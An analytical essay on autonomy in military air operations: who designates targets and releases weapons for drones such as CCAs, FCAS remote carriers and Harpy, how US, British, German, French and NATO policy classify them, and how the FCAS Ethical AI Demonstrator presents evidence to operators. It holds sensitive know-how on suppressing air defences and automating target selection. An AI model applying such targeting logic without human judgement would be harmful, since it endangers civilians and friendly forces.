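General Atomics disclosed more about another exercise, in which an F-22 directed an MQ-20, a jet drone that often stands in for the new aircraft. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*, the F-22's pilot could order manoeuvres, waypoint changes, a combat air patrol and the engagement of airborne threats. The software has little to work out after a waypoint change except the route, but it may have much more to work out after an order to engage a threat, depending on whether the pilot has already chosen the target.

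None of this tested the suppression of air defences. The Air Force intends the first generation of CCAs for air-to-air combat. The Marine Corps provides a closer American precedent, having teamed F-35B fighters with the XQ-58A Valkyrie drone for suppression missions (FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*). Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* suggests that a pilot could assign a drone to monitor and engage enemy air defences while concentrating on enemy fighters. That one order could cover sensor control, recognition, designation and weapon release, all while the pilot's attention was elsewhere. The same article treats tactical autonomy, flight control and weapons authorisation as separate functions that the Air Force has yet to test properly.

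### Who releases the weapon

In an earlier test, in July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In its announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promised that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon.

In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, said the tests confirmed that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This is consistent with the promise if the pilot chooses the action and the software only carries it out, which is step 5 on the scale. The pilot would pick a target and approve the attack, and the aircraft would get into position and launch the missile.

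Whether that is what White meant depends on the parameters the pilot enters. If he enters a particular target, a person has decided on the attack. If he enters an area, a time limit and a type of target, the software selects the target within those limits, and the aircraft is an autonomous weapon system even though the pilot set every parameter. The Air Force did not say which kind of parameters it meant. Its promise suggests that the pilot would enter a particular target, but a service could later widen the parameters and still use the words "human operator".

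### Eight uses of AI in a European design

Azzano and colleagues, the Airbus engineers, approached the question from the other end. They listed eight uses of AI in FCAS before anyone had built it:

- Mission planning and execution covers plans made before take-off and changes made in flight.
- Detection, recognition and identification finds possible targets.
- Situational awareness combines reports into one picture of the battle.
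- Guidance, navigation and control steers aircraft, including swarms.
- Threat assessment and aiming analysis uses neural networks to analyse threats and aim weapons.
- Cyber security looks for attacks on the system's computers.
- Operator training prepares the people who use it.
- Life-cycle cost reduction analyses data from production, maintenance and logistics.

The public details of the October test fit guidance, navigation and control, and perhaps mission execution. The Air Force has published nothing that places the test under detection, recognition and identification, where most of the difficulties with air defence equipment lie. The engineers' list also includes work on the ground, which makes it wider than the seven functions of a mission. A 2021 slide presentation of the white paper, FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), places the uses of AI along the sequence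 from finding a target to assessing the damage, and spreads them across the fighter, the remote carriers and the combat cloud.

Designation and weapon release do not appear as separate uses. Software that assesses threats comes close to designation, because a commander with little time will probably start with whatever it ranks highest. The engineers list weapon release as an open question for uncrewed aircraft, along with lost data links, the recovery of armed carriers and unexpected targets. Any human control over an attack would have to take effect at designation or weapon release, so their absence is a serious gap, though the engineers say their assessment is an initial one.

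They consider the last three uses relatively uncritical ethically and say that some of the others could become critical without enough human control. But they reject a strict division into acceptable and unacceptable uses because the uses depend on each other. A table that lists functions separately can miss these connections. The picture produced for situational awareness can go to a human's screen, but it can also go directly to automated functions such as mission planning. If recognition software wrongly labels a farm vehicle as a launcher, planning software could send two more carriers to look at it before any person has seen the image. The payload operator would then find three aircraft circling the vehicle and might take that as a sign that it mattered.

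The engineers also tested a checklist for trustworthy AI, written by experts appointed by the European Commission, on target recognition. They found about 90% of the questions in its transparency and accountability chapters fully applicable, but this does not show that the software would satisfy them. Engineers can ask whether operators understand the reasons for a label, for example, but they still have to build a system that makes those reasons understandable.

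### Weapons that search for radars

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy loitering munition in the late 1980s. Its users choose a search area and the kinds of radar to attack, then launch it. Harpy flies to the area and circles while searching for radar signals. When it detects a signal that matches one of the chosen kinds, it dives at the source and explodes. The basic version is fire-and-forget, so its users cannot intervene after launch.

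In *Army of None* (2018), former Pentagon official Paul Scharre contrasts Harpy with an ordinary anti-radiation missile. A fighter crew fires the missile at a radar they have detected and chosen, so the missile only has to reach it. Harpy can stay in the air for more than two hours, and the people who launch it need not know of any particular radar in the area. Both weapons steer themselves and home on a radar's signal, but they differ in designation, the choice of target. Assigning a single level of automation to each weapon as a whole would hide this difference.

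Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition, which is largely the same as the one in US Directive 3000.09. Some people will not find this alarming, because the users chose the place, the time and the type of radar. A search for fire-control radars is also less likely to lead to a civilian target than a search for lorries would be. If intelligence officers know that the only such radars on an uninhabited stretch of coast belong to the enemy, and the search lasts ten minutes, the users can foresee fairly well what Harpy will hit.

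The case for letting the Harpy loitering munition attack without further human approval gets weaker as the search gets longer and the area busier. The signal doesn't show whose radar it is or who is near the antenna. If the enemy moves a radar into a hospital car park after the launch, Harpy will still dive at it. A commander who could see the car park might wait or use a jammer instead.

The size of the area, the length of the search and the quality of the intelligence determine how much of the decision people really made. Azzano and colleagues similarly consider it a key factor for FCAS that users can set limits in space and time to suit the mission and the rules of engagement. These limits reduce the number of things that can go wrong, but they don't give anyone a chance to look at the target.

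Designers can give a human the chance to intervene. The later Israeli Harop has a camera and a data link, so an operator can choose the target and call off the attack. Intervention is easier still with a remote carrier, which can bring its weapon home. A commander who sends the carrier out with blanket approval to attack any matching radar gives up this advantage, and target designation is then as automated as it is with a Harpy.

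Harpy also shows that autonomy and AI are different, since a weapon can match a signal against a stored list without machine learning. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that writers on military technology should name the specific system they mean, because a criticism of one type does not always apply to another. A ban on weapons that use AI could exempt a simple radar-seeking weapon but cover a missile that uses image software to help it track a vehicle chosen by a person.

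### Target lists that nobody checks

The opposite case is a carrier with no weapon. Suppose it only searches for vehicles and sends a list of them, with their positions, to a command post. An officer approves the list and artillery crews fire at every entry, so there is nominally a human in the loop at two points.

If the officer approves the list without looking at the images, the software selects the targets, because the officer's review changes nothing on the list. In the earlier worked example, the camera software flagged about 13 of 200 vehicles on average, and about 10 of those were not air defence vehicles. The artillery would fire at every flagged vehicle, though neither the officer nor the gunners had chosen any of them. Adding the signals receiver would make the list 88% correct and reduce the number of people killed by mistake, but the software would still select the targets.

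Wood and colleagues would class this carrier's software as decision support, which they treat separately from autonomous weapons. They report several worries about such software, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The distinction helps in deciding which tests a product needs, but is less useful for judging what happened at the command post, where unarmed software and an inattentive officer together produced much the same result as an armed machine that picks its own targets.

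The commander need not check every entry on a list himself, but someone should have done so. Commanders have always relied on intelligence staff for this, because an air force couldn't work if a general had to study every photograph. On a traditional list, an analyst has normally examined each entry, can explain it and can answer for it. The payload operator can do the same for a carrier's list if she has time to compare the images with the signals and with earlier intelligence. The commander should therefore be able to say who examined any entry on the list. If he can't, his signature is not evidence that anyone did.

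Checking the list lets the payload operator remove vehicles that the software wrongly included, but she can't add ones that it never showed her. In the worked example the camera software missed one air defence vehicle in ten, and in the hypothetical mission it didn't label the two lorries. To catch such omissions she needs to see the whole scene as well as the list, which means moving from step 3 on the scale back to step 2. This takes longer because she then has 200 vehicles to look at instead of 13.

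## Who decides what: military doctrine and national weapons policy

A commander who signs a target list relies on other people's work, which military doctrine assigns to particular posts. National policies on autonomous weapons limit how much of that work a government will hand over to software.

### The posts in the targeting cycle

A government decides whether and where its forces may fight, and which kinds of target need approval from the capital. During the Kosovo campaign of 1999, some allied leaders reviewed individual targets themselves. Within the government's limits, the air commander, normally a general in a headquarters well behind the fighting, plans which air defences to attack, in what order and with which aircraft. A legal adviser on his staff checks proposed attacks against the law and the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision and answers for the result.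 In the hypothetical mission, the two people in the fighter carry out the plan.

NATO's sequence divides the work among these people roughly as follows:

- Find: the intelligence staff or a carrier's sensors detect a possible target. In flight, the payload operator judges whether it deserves a closer look.
- Fix: the payload operator establishes where the object is and what it is, with help from the intelligence staff.
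- Track: she keeps a sensor on it, so that the missile does not hit an empty field or a different vehicle.
- Target: a commander chooses whether to attack and by what means, with legal advice if there is time. Designation and authorisation both belong to this step.
- Engage: the mission commander orders the release of the weapon or the start of jamming.
- Assess: the payload operator reports what she can see, and the intelligence staff judge whether the battery still works.

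Real headquarters split these jobs among many more people, and titles differ between countries.

Different people can command an aircraft, have tactical control of it and operate its sensors. Command is the authority to assign missions to a force, and it carries responsibility for what the force does. Tactical control, as NATO uses the term, is narrower and means the detailed, usually local direction of movements needed for an assigned task. Someone with tactical control can send a carrier to the far side of a wood, but this does not authorise them to attack what it detects there. A sensor operator may have no control over where the aircraft flies.

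Control of a carrier can pass between people several times in one flight, as it did in the Finnish demonstration. Whoever takes over an armed carrier needs to know whether they have also received the authority to use its weapons. This is harder in NATO, because governments keep full command of their own forces and delegate a more limited authority to NATO commanders. A German carrier under a NATO commander would still be subject to German policy, and Germany could refuse a particular attack.

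The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals". On that definition, software can carry out orders but is not part of the chain, and a person must still answer for an attack that software started.

### Planned targets and targets that appear during the mission

Planners distinguish deliberate targeting, for targets known before take-off, from dynamic targeting, for those found later. For a fixed radar, the staff can study images for days, estimate who might be nearby, consult the legal adviser and choose a weapon. The crew then mainly has to check that nothing has changed.

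A mobile battery may have moved by the time such a plan is ready. The staff can still prepare for it by marking a search area, agreeing which vehicles would be worth attacking and deciding who may approve an attack. But they cannot examine a vehicle's surroundings before it arrives.

| Step | Fixed radar, planned in advance | Mobile radar, found during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Intelligence staff, days earlier | Payload operator, from a carrier's signal report |
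| Fix | Intelligence staff | Payload operator, with whatever intelligence she can reach |
| Track | Payload operator checks that it is still there | Payload operator keeps a sensor on it |
| Target | Air commander, after legal advice | Mission commander if he has the authority, otherwise the headquarters |
| Engage | Mission commander | Mission commander |
| Assess | Intelligence staff, from several sources | Payload operator first, within minutes |

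For the mobile radar, two people in one aircraft may do most of what a headquarters does for the fixed one, and they may have to do it for several targets at once. At the ILA Berlin air show, Airbus's Clive Schley said air forces must engage growing numbers of "dynamic targets", running several chains in parallel and closing each as soon as possible, according to Airforce Technology. He was arguing for AI assistance, which Airbus is developing. Software may well speed up the early steps, but one mission commander may still have to approve the attack at the end of every chain.

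The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter that foresees a shift from humans initiating actions, as they do now, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas but does not supply the ethical guidelines it calls for.

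A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the chapter, because the official was describing current practice. But the latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't see which of the commander's decisions the new edition would give to software.

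### How rules of engagement reserve or delegate the decision

Rules of engagement determine who may decide at the "target" step. A headquarters can reserve the decision, for example by forbidding missile attacks within five kilometres of a town without the air commander's approval. It can also delegate the decision, for example by letting the mission commander attack fire-control radars in a marked area until four in the morning if he has identified them and sees no civilians nearby. The rules may let the crew decide when to jam but reserve decisions about missiles for the headquarters. These examples are invented because armed forces usually keep the real rules secret.

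Reserving the decision for a headquarters delays the strike. Suppose a mobile radar stays in place for ten minutes after a carrier detects it. A second carrier and the payload operator need five minutes to identify it, and the missile needs two to reach it. A mission commander with delegated authority then has three minutes to decide. If he has to ask the headquarters and the answer takes four minutes, the missile arrives a minute after the radar has left.

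That is a reason to delegate to the mission commander, but it is a weaker reason to delegate to software than it first appears. Software could decide in seconds, but this would save at most the commander's three minutes. The five minutes of looking would remain unless the carrier also skipped the second look, which keeps the wrong vehicle from being hit.

Rules of engagement do not normally set a percentage for how certain the decision-maker must be. The subject came up in Berlin in October 2021 at the FCAS Forum (2021), a group of officers, engineers and others who discuss the responsible use of AI in the European programme. According to the minutes, the legal view was that the rules will never set a clear percentage, and that the person who acts has to be sure and is legally responsible. Another contributor replied, from an operator's point of view, that people always act on probabilities,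 with or without AI, because fog, stress or the need for a quick reaction can leave anyone unsure.

A rule can require a person to be convinced even though conviction is not certainty. A fixed confidence percentage would also mean little by itself, because the same score is less reliable on a busy road than on an empty coast.

If a carrier may attack on its own, its software can only compare a score with a threshold, and someone has to choose that threshold before take-off. An engineer or a commander would then be setting a percentage that the rules of engagement do not specify, for vehicles nobody has seen yet.

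### Why a German officer wants a human near the fight

Colonel Tobias Wandel of the Kommando Luftwaffe, the German Air Force's command, argued at the same Berlin air show that enemy cyberwarfare would limit fully digital attack chains, and that a force could not refer every decision to a three-star general in a distant bunker. "You will need a human upfront so somebody can take the moral decision," he said, according to Airforce Technology.

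Wandel's argument assumes that an enemy will sometimes cut the connection to a distant headquarters and that a person must take the moral decision. The first assumption is hard to dispute, but someone who rejected the second could conclude from the same broken connection that the carrier should decide alone. The argument is therefore good evidence about where to put the human once a government requires one, but it doesn't show that a government should require one.

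Moving the human forward has drawbacks too. A fighter crew still needs a working link to the carrier, though a shorter one. The crew has no legal adviser, sees less of the intelligence than a headquarters does, and must avoid enemy missiles. Being near the target also does not help if the rules of engagement reserve the decision to attack for a general at headquarters. Wandel's solution works only if someone has delegated that decision to the crew before the link to headquarters fails.

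Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, partly agreed with Wandel. He expects F-35 pilots to command swarms of uncrewed aircraft from the air, although he claimed that his company's AI wins 99.9% of its dogfights against human pilots. Even if that figure is accurate, it measures skill in flying and air combat, not the ability to judge a potential ground target, such as a lorry beside a radar.

### The standard in US Directive 3000.09

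The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed of these national policies and replaced a 2012 version. It sets standards for design, testing and training, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons. It bans no particular weapon, as the Pentagon pointed out on its release, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive's central standard is that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not fix a level or require a person to approve each attack. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that the United States avoided the word "control" because it could suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. The paper covers the 2012 version of the directive, but the central phrase has not changed.

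They also quote the American delegation to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes has control over the weapon but exercises little judgement. That describes the officer who approved an artillery list without looking at the images. The delegation added that automation can be a way of implementing judgement. That claim is more debatable for a carrier with advance approval, because the commander's judgement covered a type of radar and an area but not the particular vehicle or the people near it.

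Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which is justified trust in how the machine will perform. American policy uses both. Testing and training are meant to provide indirect control. The policy restores direct control when a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, by requiring it to break off or get the operator's input.

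### Two carriers under the directive

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, even if a supervisor can override it.

An armed carrier that proposes a target and waits for a person to select it is semi-autonomous. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritise vehicles, and time the shot. The carrier needs testing, trained operators and a legal review, but no special approval from senior officials. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed carriers like the one in the artillery example, so it wouldn't require the officer to look at the images before he signs. The law of war and his rules of engagement would still bind him.

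A carrier that may attack any radar of one type within a set area is an autonomous weapon. A commander who names only the type has not selected the targets, because the Department of Defense does not count a "specific type of target", such as a particular model of tank, as a specific target group.

A small change in the order could change the classification. If the commander told the carrier to attack the battery that intelligence officers located on the coast last night, the carrier could count as semi-autonomous, even though its software would still have to work out which vehicles belong to the battery. A particular battery is plausibly a discrete group, much like the "particular formation of enemy tanks" that the department gives as an example. The department calls homing missiles semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the seeker will encounter only the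 selected targets. By the same reasoning, a carrier that briefly searches an empty headland would fit the label much better than one that spends an hour searching over a busy road.

Two exemptions from senior review matter for suppression missions. The first covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment). Firlej and Taeihagh give electronic attack as an example from the 2012 version, so a carrier that chose by itself which radars to jam could probably avoid the review.

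The other exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets. The same kind of weapon defending a crewed aircraft is exempt only if it intercepts urgent or massed attacks, but the wording for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. A carrier that fired at a launcher to protect itself or the carriers beside it might qualify, as long as a supervisor could stop it in time. It is unclear whether a launcher with soldiers inside counts as a materiel target. This gap could matter because opportune suppression is often self-defence.

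### What the senior officials have to verify

An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide at both stages, together with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

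For the carrier with a set area, the officials would have to verify, among other things, that:

- its design allows appropriate human judgement in planning and use
- it finishes attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator
- its way of choosing targets takes account of risks to everything that is not a target
- operators can understand its displays and know how to switch functions on and off
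- testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who reacts
- someone will monitor it in service for changes that could make it fail

The Department of Defense lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, so a test against a few undisguised vehicles shouldn't be enough. The department requires officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but doesn't set an acceptable error rate. It says this requirement doesn't mean never engaging a target.

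Two further provisions make it harder to add autonomy without review. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review, even if commanders plan to use only the semi-autonomous mode. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment also requires a new review. The directive doesn't define how large a change must be to count as substantial, so it is unclear whether the overnight software updates that Shield AI expects would require one.

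The Air Force has promised that only a human operator will release a CCA's weapons, but it could change that policy without violating Directive 3000.09, provided the aircraft passed the directive's review.

Outsiders have few ways to check how the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon. A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, provides some evidence on related guidelines. It covered officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible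 AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project in service. The department's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are also guidance from a 2021 memo, not rules in the directive. Still, the directive makes monitoring a condition for putting an autonomous weapon into service, and three "don't know" answers suggest this may be hard to meet.

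### The revision ordered in 2026

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published update, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. The White House also asked agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make sure that their AI is controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor on the loop fits that definition at least as well as a person who approves each attack.

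Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter that June, he asked how the update would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and systems that recommend targets, from attacking American troops. Friendly fire is a risk for carriers because recognition software can identify a launcher's type without identifying which side it belongs to.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for widening the directive so that software which selects targets and directs weapons counts as an autonomous weapon system in itself. This would close part of the gap for unarmed carriers, because the policy could cover the software even if it ran in a command post. But the proposed definition applies only to software that acts without further human intervention, so it would exclude software whose target lists an officer approved, even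 if the officer never read them.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning. Lawmakers were worried about AI-generated target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, and an analyst at the Hudson Institute called the measure a "big change". If the final law keeps the measure, it would apply to a carrier that makes target lists more directly than the CSIS definition does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes only to tighten the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

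Suppliers have tried to set their own limits. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House has since ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. This leaves the decision with the government, so the wording of its own directive matters more.

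### British, German, French and NATO policy

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive on how to develop, buy and use AI. It makes named senior officers responsible for assessing the risks but does not classify weapons as permitted or forbidden. The underlying weapons policy is in the ministry's 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A carrier restricted to a set area could therefore comply, and any dispute would be over whether its limits suited the place.

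German governments have rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control. According to the FCAS Forum's summary, a joint German and French paper for the Geneva talks in June 2021 proposed that states renounce weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command and control. States could keep other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, provided that humans remained responsible and retained "appropriate/sufficient human control".

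Whether the carrier is forbidden depends largely on the word "completely". A commander who sends it into a set area for half an hour is giving an order within a chain of command, so it is probably not in the forbidden class. It would still have to meet the requirement for sufficient control, which the paper does not define. Participants in the forum seemed to hold both a strict and a loose view of that requirement. The minutes record a consensus that a human must make the decision to apply lethal force, but also a remark that direct interaction between human and machine is not required in every action. Under the strict view, a person must decide whether to attack each particular radar, whereas under the loose view the launch order can count as that decision.

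France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. In April 2021, its Defence Ethics Committee recommended that the country renounce fully autonomous weapons and accept partially autonomous ones under conditions. The committee defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond the limits set for it and act without the command assessing the situation. A partially autonomous weapon may identify and engage targets within limits of time and space after the command has assessed the situation. In principle, the recommendation would allow a remote carrier to engage radars within a set area, but it does not specify how old the command's assessment may be if a radar appears an hour into the search.

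The Franco-German paper predates two changes of government in Germany and the end of the joint fighter programme, so it is better evidence of the two countries' principles than of the orders a crew would receive today.

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to AI in general and contain no separate rule for weapons.

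| Policy | Carrier that proposes a target | Carrier that may attack within a set area |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Permitted without senior review if armed, not covered if unarmed | Permitted after two senior reviews, unless exempt or waived |
| British JSP 936 and 2022 policy | Permitted, subject to risk assessment | Permitted if the human involvement suits the context |
| German position of 2021 | Permitted with sufficient human control | Probably permitted on the loose view of that control, not on the strict one |
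| French committee's opinion of 2021 | Permitted | Permitted under conditions, unless it can exceed its own limits |
| NATO principles | Permitted if it meets the principles | Left to national policy |

An allied mission could fall under several of these policies. Suppose an unarmed American carrier compiles a target list and a NATO headquarters sends it to a German crew, which selects targets from it for an armed German carrier to attack. The American directive would not cover the first carrier because it has no weapons. The German crew would select each target, which looks like sufficient human control, but it might see only positions and labels. Unless the Americans also send the images or name the analyst who examined them, the crew can't tell whether anyone has checked that the listed vehicles are the enemy's.

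## Authorising a target: the German Ethical AI Demonstrator

The German crew in that example would need to see the evidence behind each label before selecting a target. The research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, Airbus and the Munich software company DMI built a simulator, the FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator, to explore how a screen could present this evidence. Its use case is a suppression mission in which carriers with cameras and signals receivers collect data on the equipment that supports enemy air defences.

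### Confirming a label and authorising an attack

If software labels a lorry in the video as a launcher and the payload operator presses "confirm", she has agreed only that the label is right. Whether anyone may attack the lorry also depends on whose it is, who is near it, whether jamming would be enough and what the rules of engagement allow. Authorisation is a responsible person's decision on all of these points. The decision is informed if that person can refuse and has either seen the evidence or knows who examined it.

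The operator's confirmation adds no information if she would press the button whether or not the label was correct. Her check can be treated as another sensor in the earlier worked example, where the camera software flagged an average of 3.6 air defence vehicles and 9.8 others. If she confirms every flag, 27% of the confirmed vehicles are air defence vehicles, as before. If she instead confirms 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones, that leaves 3.42 air defence vehicles and 1.96 others, and the share rises to 64%. These confirmation rates are invented, but the example shows that the value of her check depends on how much more often she confirms correct flags than false ones.

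### The group behind the demonstrator

In 2019, Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE started an expert group, now called the FCAS Forum, to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for the programme, according to Airbus' *FCAS responsible use of new technologies* (2020). The participant lists in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* include officials from the German defence and foreign ministries, air force generals, Airbus engineers, specialists in law and arms control, theologians and a novelist.

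Airbus, which hopes to sell the system, co-founded the forum and calls it independent. The Airbus manager who runs the FCAS campaign opens its meetings together with Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE. Many of the members are independent, however, and the forum publishes minutes that include criticism of the demonstrator.

Airbus contracted Fraunhofer FKIE and DMI to develop the demonstrator with advice from former fighter pilots. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, the goal was to lay the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS. In *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, Koch and Grohs (2023) set out the more modest aims of showing which requirements for AI are ethically relevant and familiarising users with AI. The demonstrator could achieve both of these aims even if nobody showed that its interface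 prevents mistaken attacks.

### Four batteries, two convoys and a limited time

The slides of *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (FCAS Forum, October 2021) set the scenario in the Swiss countryside around Affoltern am Albis. The mission is to destroy an electricity relay station. A drone with a camera flies ahead of the main force and circles above the area. The operator has to find the SA-22s that protect the station. SA-22 is NATO's name for the Russian Pantsir, a short-range air defence system with missiles, cannons and radar on a heavy lorry.

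The enemy has four SA-22 batteries. Two already protect the station when the scenario begins. One of these stays where it is, while two vehicles of the other change position. The third battery drives in from the north and the fourth from the south. An army convoy crosses the area as the third arrives, to distract the operator, and a larger one passes on the motorway as the fourth arrives. The operator therefore can't rely on a position that was correct a few minutes earlier or treat every group of military lorries as air defence.

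The vehicles are also hard to tell apart. According to the slides, many civilian and friendly military lorries look similar, tarpaulins may cover the weapons, and camouflage patterns vary. The United Arab Emirates mounts the SA-22 on German-made lorries, so the make of a lorry does not show which side it belongs to. FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) adds that software might mistake the SA-22 for a four-axle construction vehicle, and that the equipment on the lorry can look different in transport than when ready to fire.

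The operator has to assess as many vehicles as possible before the enemy detects the drone and shoots it down. The slides don't specify how long she has. Counting assessed vehicles could encourage her to confirm quickly, unless the exercise also counts her mistakes.

### The operator's task with and without AI

In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, Koch (2022) wanted users to do the task both with and without AI so that they could compare the two. Without AI, the operator points the carrier's sensors, searches the video for vehicles, decides what each one is and follows it as it moves.

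The German Air Force considered it hopeless to recognise the target in this scenario without AI, according to the FCAS Forum minutes of October 2021. This is a professional judgement about a deliberately difficult exercise, and the minutes give no measurements to support it. If the judgement is correct, it is a strong reason to let software search for the target. But an operator who can't find a launcher unaided is also unlikely to notice one that the software has missed.

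With AI, Koch's design works roughly like this:

1. The software highlights relevant objects in the video and adds a vehicle type and a certainty level. In a mock-up on the October slides, the four highlighted vehicles have scores of 62%, 65%, 70% and 83%.
2. The operator selects an object and can open a confirmation dialogue with more detail.
3. The dialogue shows a magnified image and marks the features that led the software to its label. The mock-up points to a radar and a cannon.
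4. The dialogue shows how confident each type of sensor is and which one, if any, tipped the balance towards "hostile". The operator can also bring in more data sources.
5. Software checks the rules of engagement as far as fixed algorithms can, and the operator confirms that the check has been made.
6. She confirms the target, rejects it or marks it for further investigation.

The sensor breakdown in step 4 may be the most useful part. Suppose a lorry beside a farm has an overall score of 83%. The dialogue might show that the camera software gives a high score but the receiver has detected no radar signal. The lorry could be an SA-22 with its radar off, a dummy or a construction vehicle. Seeing this breakdown, the operator could mark the lorry for investigation and ask for a second carrier to view it from another side.

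Going through these steps takes time. When the designers first presented their idea, at the FCAS Forum meeting in April 2021, someone objected that 30 seconds for a decision in an aircraft was very unrealistic and that 3 to 5 seconds was more usual, according to the minutes. In five seconds an operator could look at one magnified image, but could hardly compare sensors and check the rules as well. The reply was that the system should process data early enough to give her more time, and that flying would no longer be the crew's main task. This is plausible for a lorry the carrier has watched for several minutes, but less so for one that has just driven out of a wood.

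### What the team built

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the working version that the team had by 2023, which runs in a web browser. The user watches a simulated video from Airbus's pilot training environment, in which military vehicles stand among civilian buildings. Airbus's recognition software processes the video, so the AI is real even though the landscape is artificial. The user can click one of three buttons below the video to confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for investigation.

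| Part of the interface | Koch's design of 2022 | Version that Osswald and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted objects with a vehicle type | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of the features behind a label | Yes | Yes, as a heatmap |
| Contribution of each sensor | Yes | No, video only |
| Check of the rules of engagement | Yes | Not described |
| Comparison with and without AI | Yes | Not described |

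The working version therefore lacks the signals data that would help most with the lorry beside the farm. At the forum in October 2021, the designers had called the scenario a very first step and accepted that a real situation would also require this data. Without it, users can't practise dealing with conflicting camera and receiver data, where a human check could be most valuable.

### How the heatmap explains a label

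Airbus supplied its recognition software as a black box, which means that the team could feed it images and see the results but not examine how it works inside. They therefore used LIME, a method that needs only inputs and outputs. For images, LIME usually divides the picture into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the score changes. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

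score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and b is the estimated score with every patch hidden. The weight wᵢ estimates how much patch i raises the score. The heatmap colours each patch by its weight.

Suppose the patch with the missile tubes has a weight of 0.40 and the patch of ground beside the lorry has a weight of 0.05. The label then depends mainly on the weapon. If the weights were reversed, the operator would have good reason to reject the label or investigate. A heatmap could therefore expose the shortcut that Shaya found in radar images, where a network could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

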